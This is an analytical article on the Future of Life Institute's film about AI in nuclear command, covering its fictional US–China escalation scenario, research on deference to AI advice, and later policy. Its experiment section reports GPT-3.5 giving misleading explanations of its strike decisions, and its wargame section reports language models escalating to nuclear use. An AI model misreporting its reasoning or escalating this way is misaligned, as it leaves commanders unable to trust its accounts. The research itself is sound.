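# "Artificial Escalation": the Future of Life Institute's film about AI in nuclear command, and how it was received

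## Why FLI made a film about AI and nuclear weapons

*Artificial Escalation* (2023) is a short fictional film about a nuclear crisis between the United States and China in 2032, after both countries have built artificial intelligence (AI) into their military command systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and nuclear weapons, made the film with the production company Space Film & VFX and released it on 17 July 2023. It was part of FLI's Futures programme, which uses storytelling and scenario planning to explore possible futures, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report*.

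By that summer FLI was already known for another campaign, a March 2023 open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. TIME reported that more than 30,000 people signed it. The letter concerned advanced AI in general, while the film dealt with one narrow use of AI, in the systems through which a state decides whether to fire nuclear weapons.

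### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American version is more than 30 years old and has more than 200 separate systems, according to *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear security. Jill Hruby had earlier run Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

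In the American system, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile launch and trigger an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado. Analysts there check the alert against ground radar and verify the missile's path and likely target. If they believe the alert, they pass it on to military and political leaders, who would have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by intercontinental missiles. Some states may plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming weapons land. Under such a policy, a false alarm that gets past the analysts could start a war.

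Hruby and Miller considered four places where AI could come in:

- **Communications.** Software could help to block cyberattacks and find new routes for messages when links fail.
- **Early warning.** It could combine data from many sensors and tell missiles from decoys or noise faster than analysts can.
- **Decision support.** It could assemble a picture of the conflict and recommend responses, which a person then accepts or rejects.
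- **Automated retaliatory launch.** The system itself could fire back after an attack.

The Soviet Union came closest to automated launch with Perimeter, a backup system it deployed in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership failed, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Most analysts believe a person still had to authorise the launch.

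A "human in the loop" must approve an action before a system carries it out, while a human "on the loop" only supervises. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, told Congress that people should be on the loop for nuclear missile detection, because machines are faster.

Meaningful human control is a stricter standard than having a human in the loop, because the person must have the time, information and understanding to judge the action. FLI's literature review *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), issued the same month as the film, links the standard to people deciding the targets, the time, place and manner of use, and the final order. An officer who has a minute to approve the only option on a screen is in the loop but has far less control than the standard requires.

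The stricter standard is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. But people often distrust a machine's advice at first, especially when it contradicts their experience, and some studies find that they later come to trust it too much. Hruby and Miller counted both too little trust and too much as risks.

### What specialists had written by 2023

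FLI took its map of the dangers from Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the final report of a two-year project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They sorted the risks into three layers, from the general to the specifically nuclear:

| Layer | Main risks |
|---|---|
| AI in general | Unpredictable machine learning, unreliable autonomous systems, exposure to hacking, false signals and poisoned training data |
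| AI in any military use | Faster warfare, misread intentions, weaker human control over force, spread to non-state groups |
| AI connected with nuclear weapons | Lost confidence that one's own weapons would survive a first strike, escalation by accident, and deliberate nuclear use by a state that AI has left behind in conventional arms |

The layers call for different remedies. Nuclear-armed states can negotiate alert levels among themselves, but they are unlikely to make machine learning predictable without the help of the companies and academics who build it.

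One participant in the SIPRI workshops imagined how such a crisis might grow. Sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown object under water. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, American sensors register the change, and the United States raises its own alert level. The object is an underwater surveillance drone that a US ally without nuclear weapons has lost control of, and the ally has not told Washington. Boulanin and colleagues called this scenario a remote possibility.

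Workshop participants were more sceptical that a state would launch a first strike because software predicted an enemy attack. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so such software would have to learn from simulations, and leaders would probably look for confirmation elsewhere. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone as the decisive trigger for nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much. FLI's review reproduces the three layers and adds that geopolitics can make the technical risks better or worse, but it leaves out the doubt that AI alone would be the decisive trigger.

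FLI also gave a rather pessimistic reading of the NTI paper. In its review, FLI said that some uses of AI, especially in communications, may make nuclear relations more stable, but that the "vast majority" have uncertain or destabilising effects. This roughly matches the comparison near the end of Hruby and Miller, where communications comes out best, automated launch comes out worst, and early warning and decision support both need close study. The paper's executive summary is more positive. It puts decision support beside communications as relatively low in risk and "likely stabilizing", because a fuller picture of events could relieve the pressure to use nuclear weapons.

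That difference matters to the film because its commanders rely on AI that is supposed to give them better intelligence and more time. FLI dramatised a use that the NTI paper said could help if states introduced it carefully. Automated launch would have been easier to criticise, since hardly any specialist defends it.

The US State Department's arms control bureau had also asked CNA, a research organisation, to study how AI could affect nuclear risks. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) published the results as *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* in April, three months before the film. They thought it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI.

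In *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), an op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that accompanied the film, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of FLI quoted a call for an American system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two military educators, had proposed it because they feared that faster weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. US decision makers had rejected launch without people in the loop. AI seems more likely to influence nuclear decisions indirectly. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that the updated NC3 system would exchange information with the Pentagon's new command network for conventional forces, which observers expected to use AI. A mistaken analysis could then pass from the conventional network into the nuclear one, even if nobody had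 decided to put AI in charge of any part of the nuclear system.

### From "Slaughterbots" to nuclear command

No AI system has yet caused a nuclear crisis, so any account of one has to be hypothetical. The SIPRI workshops developed such scenarios for specialists. FLI wanted to reach a wider audience, and it had used short films to present hypothetical scenarios to the public before.

The 2017 film "Slaughterbots" warned of weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. FLI released a sequel, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", on 13 December 2021, in which armies and other groups use such weapons against particular kinds of people. Jones (2021) announced the sequel in *Special Newsletter* and called the first film viral, but gave no viewing figures.

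Jones also acknowledged that some critics had found the 2017 scenario unrealistic and technically unfeasible. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, made a prominent version of this criticism in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He objected less to the drones themselves than to the assumptions that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction and that defences against them would fail. FLI replied in 2021 that such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield and that similar ones were in development. This addresses the charge of technical impossibility, but not Scharre's doubts about mass production and defences.

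The sequel also offered a remedy, which the critics had not asked for. It promoted the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people, shortly before a United Nations meeting in Geneva on the subject. FLI released *Artificial Escalation* in much the same way, alongside a policy paper and an op-ed, the day before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI.

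### What "WarGames" and "The Day After" changed

FLI's belief that fiction can influence policy also draws on two American films from 1983. In November 2023, four months after *Artificial Escalation*, FLI gave its Future of Life Award to the screenwriters of "WarGames", Walter Parkes and Larry Lasker, and to three makers of "The Day After": the television executive Brandon Stoddard, the screenwriter Edward Hume and the director Nicholas Meyer. In its announcement, *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), FLI credits both films with a direct role in shaping policy, though the evidence is much better for one film than for the other.

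"WarGames" is a thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release in June 1983, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". An extract from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* on Barnes & Noble's website describes how the president's question led to studies and meetings that ended in a directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. FLI puts the delay at 18 months and Kaplan at 15, but FLI's account otherwise holds up. However, the film changed computer security, not nuclear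 policy.

FLI makes a larger claim about "The Day After", a television film that shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Some 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983 (Kimball 2023, *40 Years After ‘The Day After’*). Citing Reagan's memoirs, FLI says the film changed his mind about nuclear policy and led him to sign the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

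Reagan's diary gives this only partial support. He saw a tape of the film on 10 October and wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as an argument for what his administration was already doing. In the same entry he described a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience", and mentioned talking with his secretary of state about opening channels to the Soviets, whom he thought paranoid about being attacked. So several other things were pushing him in the same direction around the time he saw the film.

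Historians and other writers disagree about how much influence *The Day After* had. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH's *Forty years after 'The Day After'* (2023) that public opinion moved only nominally, since it already favoured disarmament. He also said that, according to historians, the film led to a reversal in Reagan's rhetoric, tone and policy. But according to Craig, Reagan had not shared his military's views on a winnable nuclear war, which makes it harder to credit the film with converting him. The treaty came four years later and needed Soviet agreement. Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the conventional explanation for it is the American arms buildup, an explanation former Soviet leaders reject. The film probably deepened a fear Reagan already had, but the record does not show that it led directly to the treaty.

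### Tegmark's case for the film

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI, told TIME in a 2023 interview that he wanted the film to show how AI could drive escalation faster than people can assess events, signal their intentions and step back. World leaders were then discussing AI as a threat to international security, and he considered this kind of escalation one of the major dangers.

The interviewer asked whether the military could simply put enough guardrails in place to keep AI from deciding who lives and dies. Tegmark replied that the US government opposed a treaty that would force its adversaries to adopt such guardrails. He added that guardrails would not address cyber vulnerabilities or uncertainty over what is true, and that nominal human involvement, "as we saw in the film", does not amount to meaningful control.

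His second reply is the strongest. Requiring a president to approve every launch does not help much if the president is acting on a false warning, though better security and independent checks on sensor data might. The third has a weakness because a scripted film is not evidence of how officers behave. Research on automation bias provides some of that evidence, but it also finds that some people trust machines too little.

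The interview soon moved on to Tegmark's greatest worry, human extinction caused by AI that outsmarts people. *Artificial Escalation* is about a more ordinary kind of failure. Tegmark and his co-authors wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that stories about losing control of AI usually involve a machine that turns on people or a villain who misuses it. They thought it more realistic that people would willingly hand over control while believing they still had it.

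## The story the film tells and how plausible it is

In *Artificial Escalation*, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that their new AI systems have sped everything up just as a crisis begins. According to FLI's project page, the commanders have little time to work out what is happening and even less to stop it. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people take part in the decisions throughout but defer to the machines.

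Most of the detail comes from FLI's *Artificial Escalation: The Backstory*, a separate document on which FLI based the film. It gives times to the second, missile counts and the cause of each mistake. FLI mentions none of these when it describes the film, so some of the steps below may not appear on screen.

### From a stray drone to nuclear war

In the backstory, the US military agrees in 2027 to buy a decision-support system called TLDR from Stratoenergetics, the fictional company behind the "slaughterbots" of FLI's earlier films. The developers train TLDR on simulations until it gives nearly the same advice as a team of human experts, but faster. It enters full service in 2030 and gives sound advice in several incidents around Taiwan. China builds a similar system, TLDR-China.

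Governments in the film also make bad choices that have nothing to do with AI. The United States gives Taiwan cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and allows no inspections. China abandons its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and moves to launch on warning. The two countries never set up a reliable way to talk in a crisis.

At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR correctly identifies it and offers several options, and Taiwan's commanders choose to shoot it down. Chinese commanders consider this an overreaction. They have also been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking system, and have made such a test a priority in TLDR-China's settings. TLDR-China recommends the test. People make both decisions, and the advice the Chinese commanders receive largely reflects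 the priority they set.

By 2:26, a cyberattack on Taiwan's network is under way. That network connects to the American one, which connects to US nuclear command, a link Washington has publicly denied. Nobody has firmly barred the hacking software from nuclear systems, so it breaks into them on its own through a fax machine in Nebraska. TLDR requests a higher alert, and an operator at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado accepts at 2:27.

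For the next stretch, machines act alone:

- **2:28:13:** Chinese software that monitors US nuclear command detects the change and goes on higher alert.
- **2:28:23:** American software detects the Chinese alert. TLDR raises the readiness of US and Taiwanese missile defences, which it may do without approval.
- **2:28:29:** China's threat-assessment system detects this. Its training includes the assumption that the United States would ready its missile defences early in a first strike, though American plans actually do so late. The system orders fixed missile sites to harden and mobile launchers to move.
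- **2:28:35:** American software detects the missile preparations.
- **2:28:37:** China's procedure for protecting its missiles also starts feeding false data to US information systems, "without anyone deliberately choosing to do so".

People return to the process at about 2:29 but mostly approve what the software suggests. TLDR's designers programmed it to overreact with any measure that does not directly kill, since a person can always reject the suggestion. It proposes "cyberdefenses" that are partly attacks, and later DEFCON 2, the second-highest US alert level. American officers accept DEFCON 2 almost as if it were an order, although TLDR has hardly any training for such a situation. Chinese officers accept a growing cyberoffensive against Taiwan and agree to send small autonomous underwater drones closer to the American submarines they are following.

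One of these drones gets too close to the USS Nebraska, which carries 162 nuclear warheads, and the crew fires a decoy torpedo. The drone has no order to attack, but it has instructions to avoid capture, so it blows itself up beside the hull. The submarine sinks with everyone aboard. People had accepted the recommendation that brought the drone there, but China's commanders do not know that it has sunk the submarine.

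The crisis then becomes slower and more political. Between 2:50 and 3:15 the US National Security Council debates a response, and the president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 of China's nuclear warheads. The Americans consider this proportionate, but to China it looks like part of a first strike. By 3:32 Taiwan, which believes it is at war, has followed an existing plan and fired 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles at Chinese bases. The missiles take 30 to 90 minutes to arrive, which would be long enough to explain that they are not nuclear if there were a line of communication that both sides trusted.

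China concludes that the missiles may well be nuclear, and at 3:51 it begins launching its remaining 376 land-based warheads. Four minutes later, the United States launches 699. In all, 1,023 warheads reach their targets.

### How many people die

In the backstory, the war kills several hundred million people in its first week. Soot then blocks out the sun, food production falls to 27% of its pre-war level over five years, and nearly 8 billion people are left to starve. That is more than nine in ten of the roughly 8.6 billion people the world will have in 2032. FLI gives a lower figure on its project page, where it says a nuclear winter could kill two in three people.

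FLI cites the same research in both places. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. They modelled crops and fisheries in six war scenarios, which put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.

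They also used the world population of 2010, about 6.7 billion, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022). Five billion deaths would be about three-quarters of that population but a little under two-thirds of today's more than 8 billion people, which is probably how FLI arrived at two in three.

The backstory's figure of "nearly 8 billion" people starving is much harder to defend. It is higher than the estimate for a US–Russian war, even though China has far fewer warheads than Russia. It also doesn't follow from the backstory's own numbers. If 27% of the food remained and people shared it evenly, about 2.3 billion could still eat as before, which leaves about 6.3 billion without food. Hoarding and the collapse of trade could make things worse, and "starve" might include people who go hungry but survive, but the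 figure still looks exaggerated.

### How much of the disaster depends on AI

Without AI, the drone could still stray, Taiwan could still shoot it down, and Chinese hackers could still end up in the wrong network. But the 24-second chain, which raises the alert on both sides, would disappear, and so would the drone that sinks the submarine. The sinking prompts the American attack on Chinese warheads, which later helps convince China that a first strike has begun.

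AI matters much less in the last hour. Taiwan fires its missiles according to a human plan, and the American president chooses to sabotage Chinese warheads. China launches because it has a launch-on-warning policy, the missiles could be nuclear, and nobody can reassure it. This fits the SIPRI researchers' doubt that AI alone would be the decisive trigger.

The backstory also complicates Tegmark's point about speed. The crisis lasts 93 minutes, from the drone's malfunction to China's launch, and the machines outpace people for less than one of those minutes. There was time for a phone call, but by then both sides had seen a great deal of false evidence and might not have believed the caller. The backstory is a better argument against acting on bad information than against speed itself.

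### The argument in the Bulletin

In the op-ed, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark argue more generally that even carefully tested systems can become unpredictable when they interact with a rival's, because each reacts to the other. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge.

The crash shows that automated systems can create a crisis nobody wanted, and that safeguards can help stop one. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped halt the fall, prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. A country can't cancel a missile launch, but it could require a pause, which TLDR did not have, before software changes an alert level.

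The op-ed's point about training data is stronger. Developers would have to rely on simulations without knowing everything an adversary can do. The mistake at 2:28:29 is a good example. China's system works as intended, but its designers were wrong about American plans.

The authors also warn that hackers could exploit networked systems and that a failure in one part could spread to the rest. Old nuclear systems without AI are vulnerable too, and the hacking software in the backstory targets US nuclear command partly because some of it is outdated. AI integration adds more connections, and more software that acts on whatever comes through them.

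Their argument about truth is that AI-made misinformation makes it harder to know what is real, and that automation weakens the personal contacts through which adversaries used to reassure each other. The false data in the backstory illustrates the first point, but the backstory doesn't support the second, because the two governments distrusted each other too much ever to set up a channel.

Finally, the authors expect people under pressure to defer to a system whose reasoning they can't follow. The film depends heavily on this claim, which researchers can test.

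### An experiment on deference

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao ran an experiment with 113 people for an undergraduate thesis, and summarised the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Participants saw five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

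One group had no AI advice. Another had an "AI" adviser that was reliable in the first four crises, and a third had one that made an obvious mistake in one of those crises. Tao wrote the advice for both. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the adviser gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
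| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made a mistake | 9.1% |

Reliable advice more than tripled the launch rate, and a single earlier mistake removed the effect. This suggests that the commanders in the backstory, who had seen TLDR get several incidents right, would be more likely to launch on its advice. The result also fits the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alert of five incoming American missiles to be false. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested.

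The percentages come from small groups, representing 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and more than two-thirds of those with the reliable adviser still refused to launch. Tao also did not include a group with a human adviser, so people may simply follow confident advice from anyone, whether human or AI.

Real leaders might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful because they are stressed and have trusted the system for years. I think the experiment is decent evidence that deference happens, but weak evidence of how often it would happen in a command centre.

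Tao ran the same test on two language models, ten times per condition. Neither model launched without advice. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation attributed the decision to the warning data and did not mention the adviser. A commander who asked such a system to explain its decision could get a misleading answer.

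### Language models in simulated crises

A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

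In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. Threats of strategic nuclear strikes occurred in 76% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions. All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. The opponent could not tell that these were accidents, much as China's commanders in the film's backstory can't tell what the Americans intend.

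These results sound worse than they are, because the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model playing to win such a game will make few concessions. There were also no human players for comparison.

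Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

The more useful finding is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Even so, a military could misjudge how a system would behave in a crisis if it relied on results from calm conditions, such as TLDR's good record before 2032.

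The study only partly supports the op-ed's argument about interacting systems. Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn against a copy of itself, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Whether two systems escalate seems to depend a lot on which systems they are and what they have been told.

Leo Keay thinks the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation, as he explains in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Keay ran more detailed simulations, including one of a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and it came when a side was about to lose the conventional war. These results make the film's jump to a full exchange look less likely. But Keay was studying American nuclear strategy in a war already under way, whereas in the film China launches because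 it misreads an attack.

### Would leaders let AI decide?

Peter Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher), thinks the worry is misplaced. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Singer argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. Leaders, in Singer's view, trust their own judgement too much to hand over that decision or follow a machine blindly, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Singer lists FLI among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war.

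This is a good objection to films in which a computer launches the missiles, but it doesn't apply to *Artificial Escalation*. In the film's backstory, people keep control of the launch, and AI affects what they believe when they decide. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne making a similar point, that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos but models already advise human strategists.

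Singer's confidence in presidents also doesn't extend to the operator who accepts a higher alert at 2:27 a.m. Singer shares many of FLI's concerns, including arms races, deception and weapons that leave leaders less time, and expects miscalculation to be "almost certain" when rival military AI systems first meet in a real crisis. They still disagree, mostly about whether AI will get into nuclear command at all. Singer has the better evidence on what militaries say they want, though the United States denies having the link described in the backstory.

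### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, thinks faster analysis in early warning might give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. AI might also help to verify treaties. But Messmer is cautious, and warns about false alarms, the shortage of crisis data and the difficulty of explaining a neural network's conclusions. In 2003 US Patriot air defences shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop.

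FLI's best reply is that the commanders in the film also adopted AI to get better information and more time. Faster detection doesn't give anyone more time if the other side's software reacts to every precaution within seconds.

But that reply applies only to systems that can act. TLDR could raise the readiness of missile defences without human approval, and China's system could move missiles. If both systems could only have reported what they detected, a person would have had to approve each step between 2:28:13 and 2:28:37.

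## How FLI used the film in policy work, 2023 to 2026

On 17 July 2023, the day the film was released, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark ended their op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by pointing to the next day's UN Security Council meeting on AI, and urged governments to "set hard limits". According to FLI's newsletter *Hollywood Talks AI*, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the meeting that humans need to keep control over nuclear weapons, and called on states to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. The film is unlikely to have influenced his remarks, since it had come out only the day before.

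### What FLI asked for

Alongside the film, FLI published a project page, the backstory, a policy primer (its literature review on AI in nuclear command), the op-ed and a newsletter item. On the project page, FLI asked viewers to learn more about the risks and its work on them, and to share the film and the page. The page did not include a petition or a suggestion to write to a legislator.

This request is mild for a film about nuclear war. The 2021 sequel to "Slaughterbots" had promoted a specific treaty proposal, and "Artificial Escalation" may have asked for less partly because there was no similar negotiation to support. In the policy primer, FLI points out that the UN forum on autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has no mandate to consider nuclear weapons.

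FLI asked more of governments, but some of its documents are firmer than others. The op-ed calls AI integration into nuclear command "a terrible idea". The primer lists options that other organisations had proposed and states that it does not reflect FLI's own policy positions. A legislator who read both would have found a clear warning and a long list of options, but little guidance on what to do first.

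The backstory gives some idea of which options matter most, because each of the main ones bears on a particular moment in it:

| Option in the primer | Moment in the story | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban automated launch and strictly regulate decision support | TLDR raises the readiness of missile defences without approval | The ban would change nothing, because people order every launch. Strict rules for TLDR could have interrupted the chain of alerts. |
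| Meaningful human control over nuclear use | American officers accept DEFCON 2 almost as an order | Only if the standard also covered alert levels |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | China, which has dropped this policy, fires first | Yes, if China kept its promise under pressure |
| Lower alert status, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles | China launches 19 minutes after Taiwan fires cruise missiles that need at least 30 to arrive | Probably, because the missiles would have landed and turned out to be conventional |
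| Stronger hotlines | Both sides try to reach each other and fail | Perhaps, if each believed what the other told it |

The two options that would probably have helped most, no first use and lower alert status, have little to do with AI. People have argued about both since the Cold War. They would have been hard to maintain in the story because the United States had just sabotaged many of China's warheads. A country that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to break a promise not to fire first.

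The primer includes an argument from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, for making promises that nobody can verify. The commission wanted the United States, Russia and China all to declare that only people can authorise nuclear use. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country has less reason to build a risky command system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. But the argument works only where some confidence already exists, and the two governments in the film have almost none.

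FLI also lists a rule that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information. The rule would not have helped in the film's backstory, where China has two sources, the incoming missiles and the sabotage of its warheads, and misreads both even though both are real.

### How the title became a policy term

FLI did take positions of its own four months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), a paper published on 14 November that made recommendations to the US government. The paper also used "artificial escalation" as a general term for a kind of unintended escalation in which rival AI systems base their calculations on moves or information from other AI systems, not from human judgement. Each reaction then gives the other side's system something new to react to. In a footnote, the paper cited the film as a dramatised account of how this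 could happen.

The policy term "artificial escalation" covers less than the film of the same name. Its definition fits the 24 seconds of machine reactions in the backstory very well, but not the last hour, when people made the main choices.

Chaudhry and Klein also explained why commanders might let this happen. Commanders who assume the enemy decides at machine speed will want to do the same, and will defer more and more to their own software. That leaves less time to talk to the other side and makes striking first more tempting.

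They were less careful about how far people defer to machines. They wrote that studies suggest people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's report of an enemy launch, whether or not it was right. They cited a BBC News article as evidence of such bias in other fields. But most people in Tao's experiment rejected even a reliable adviser's call to strike, although some may have believed the warning and still not wanted to start a nuclear war.

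The paper makes six recommendations:

1. Prohibit or tightly restrict AI in the riskiest parts of military decision-making, and require meaningful human control at each step of nuclear decisions.
2. Require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons.
3. Renounce nuclear first strikes and expand the hotlines to adversaries.
4. Set an example internationally, and strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
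5. Audit and stress-test AI systems before the military buys them.
6. Fund research on managing the risks, including ways to keep military decisions at human speed.

The first recommendation closes a gap in the primer, which calls for meaningful human control only over nuclear use. In the film, people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they lose control of the alerts beforehand. The recommendation's phrase "each step" would include those alerts.

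All six recommendations are for Washington. Artificial escalation requires two sides, but changes by one side can still help prevent it. In the film, if the American software had waited for an officer before raising the readiness of missile defences, China's system would not have had that change to react to six seconds later. The difficulty is persuading commanders to accept being slower than an enemy they expect to be fast.

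The second recommendation would replace a looser rule, a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Chaudhry and Klein thought this wording could allow very little judgment in some operations, and new leaders at the Pentagon could change the directive.

### Did policymakers see the film?

An item in FLI's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act*, titled "Screening 'Artificial Escalation' in Congress", suggests that FLI brought the film to Congress. We can't tell from this which legislators attended or whether the screening changed anyone's mind. There appears to be no public record of a similar screening for diplomats or military officers.

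FLI certainly wrote for policymakers, but someone could read the primer or the November paper without ever watching the film.

### The 2023 bill

Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck had already proposed a bill on AI and nuclear launch when the film came out. The House version dates from 26 April 2023, according to LegiScan, so the film cannot have inspired the bill.

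The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have banned federal spending on launching nuclear weapons, or selecting or engaging targets for them, with autonomous weapons systems that lack meaningful human control. It defined such control as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over "the time, location, and manner of use". FLI used almost the same words in its July primer and may have taken them from the earlier bill.

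In a press release published by Framingham Source, a local news site in Massachusetts, Markey's office presented the bill as a way to turn existing policy into law. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The bill covered targeting and launch but left out most of the actions that inform the president's decision.

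It would therefore not have applied to TLDR's advice, or to most of what goes wrong in the film.

Markey later offered similar language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Fox News reported. The original bill is now defunct, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals.

### Biden, Xi and the defence act

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024).

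The United States and China destroy each other in the film, and the commission on AI had recommended seeking such a commitment from China. But neither White House document gives a reason to think the film contributed to the understanding. The understanding would also have made little difference in the film's backstory, where both governments could claim to have kept it until the end.

The following month, a statement on the subject became US law as section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected it with the position Biden and Xi had taken. In the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress says that AI offers opportunities to make strategic communications and early warning more secure, provided it does not make critical nuclear systems easier to compromise.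 The section also makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that positive human actions are required to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

This is weaker than the 2023 bill because it does not withhold money or define meaningful human control. Like the bill, it protects the execution of a decision better than the information the decision is based on. A system like TLDR could probably meet the requirement for positive human action, since someone would still have to carry out the order.

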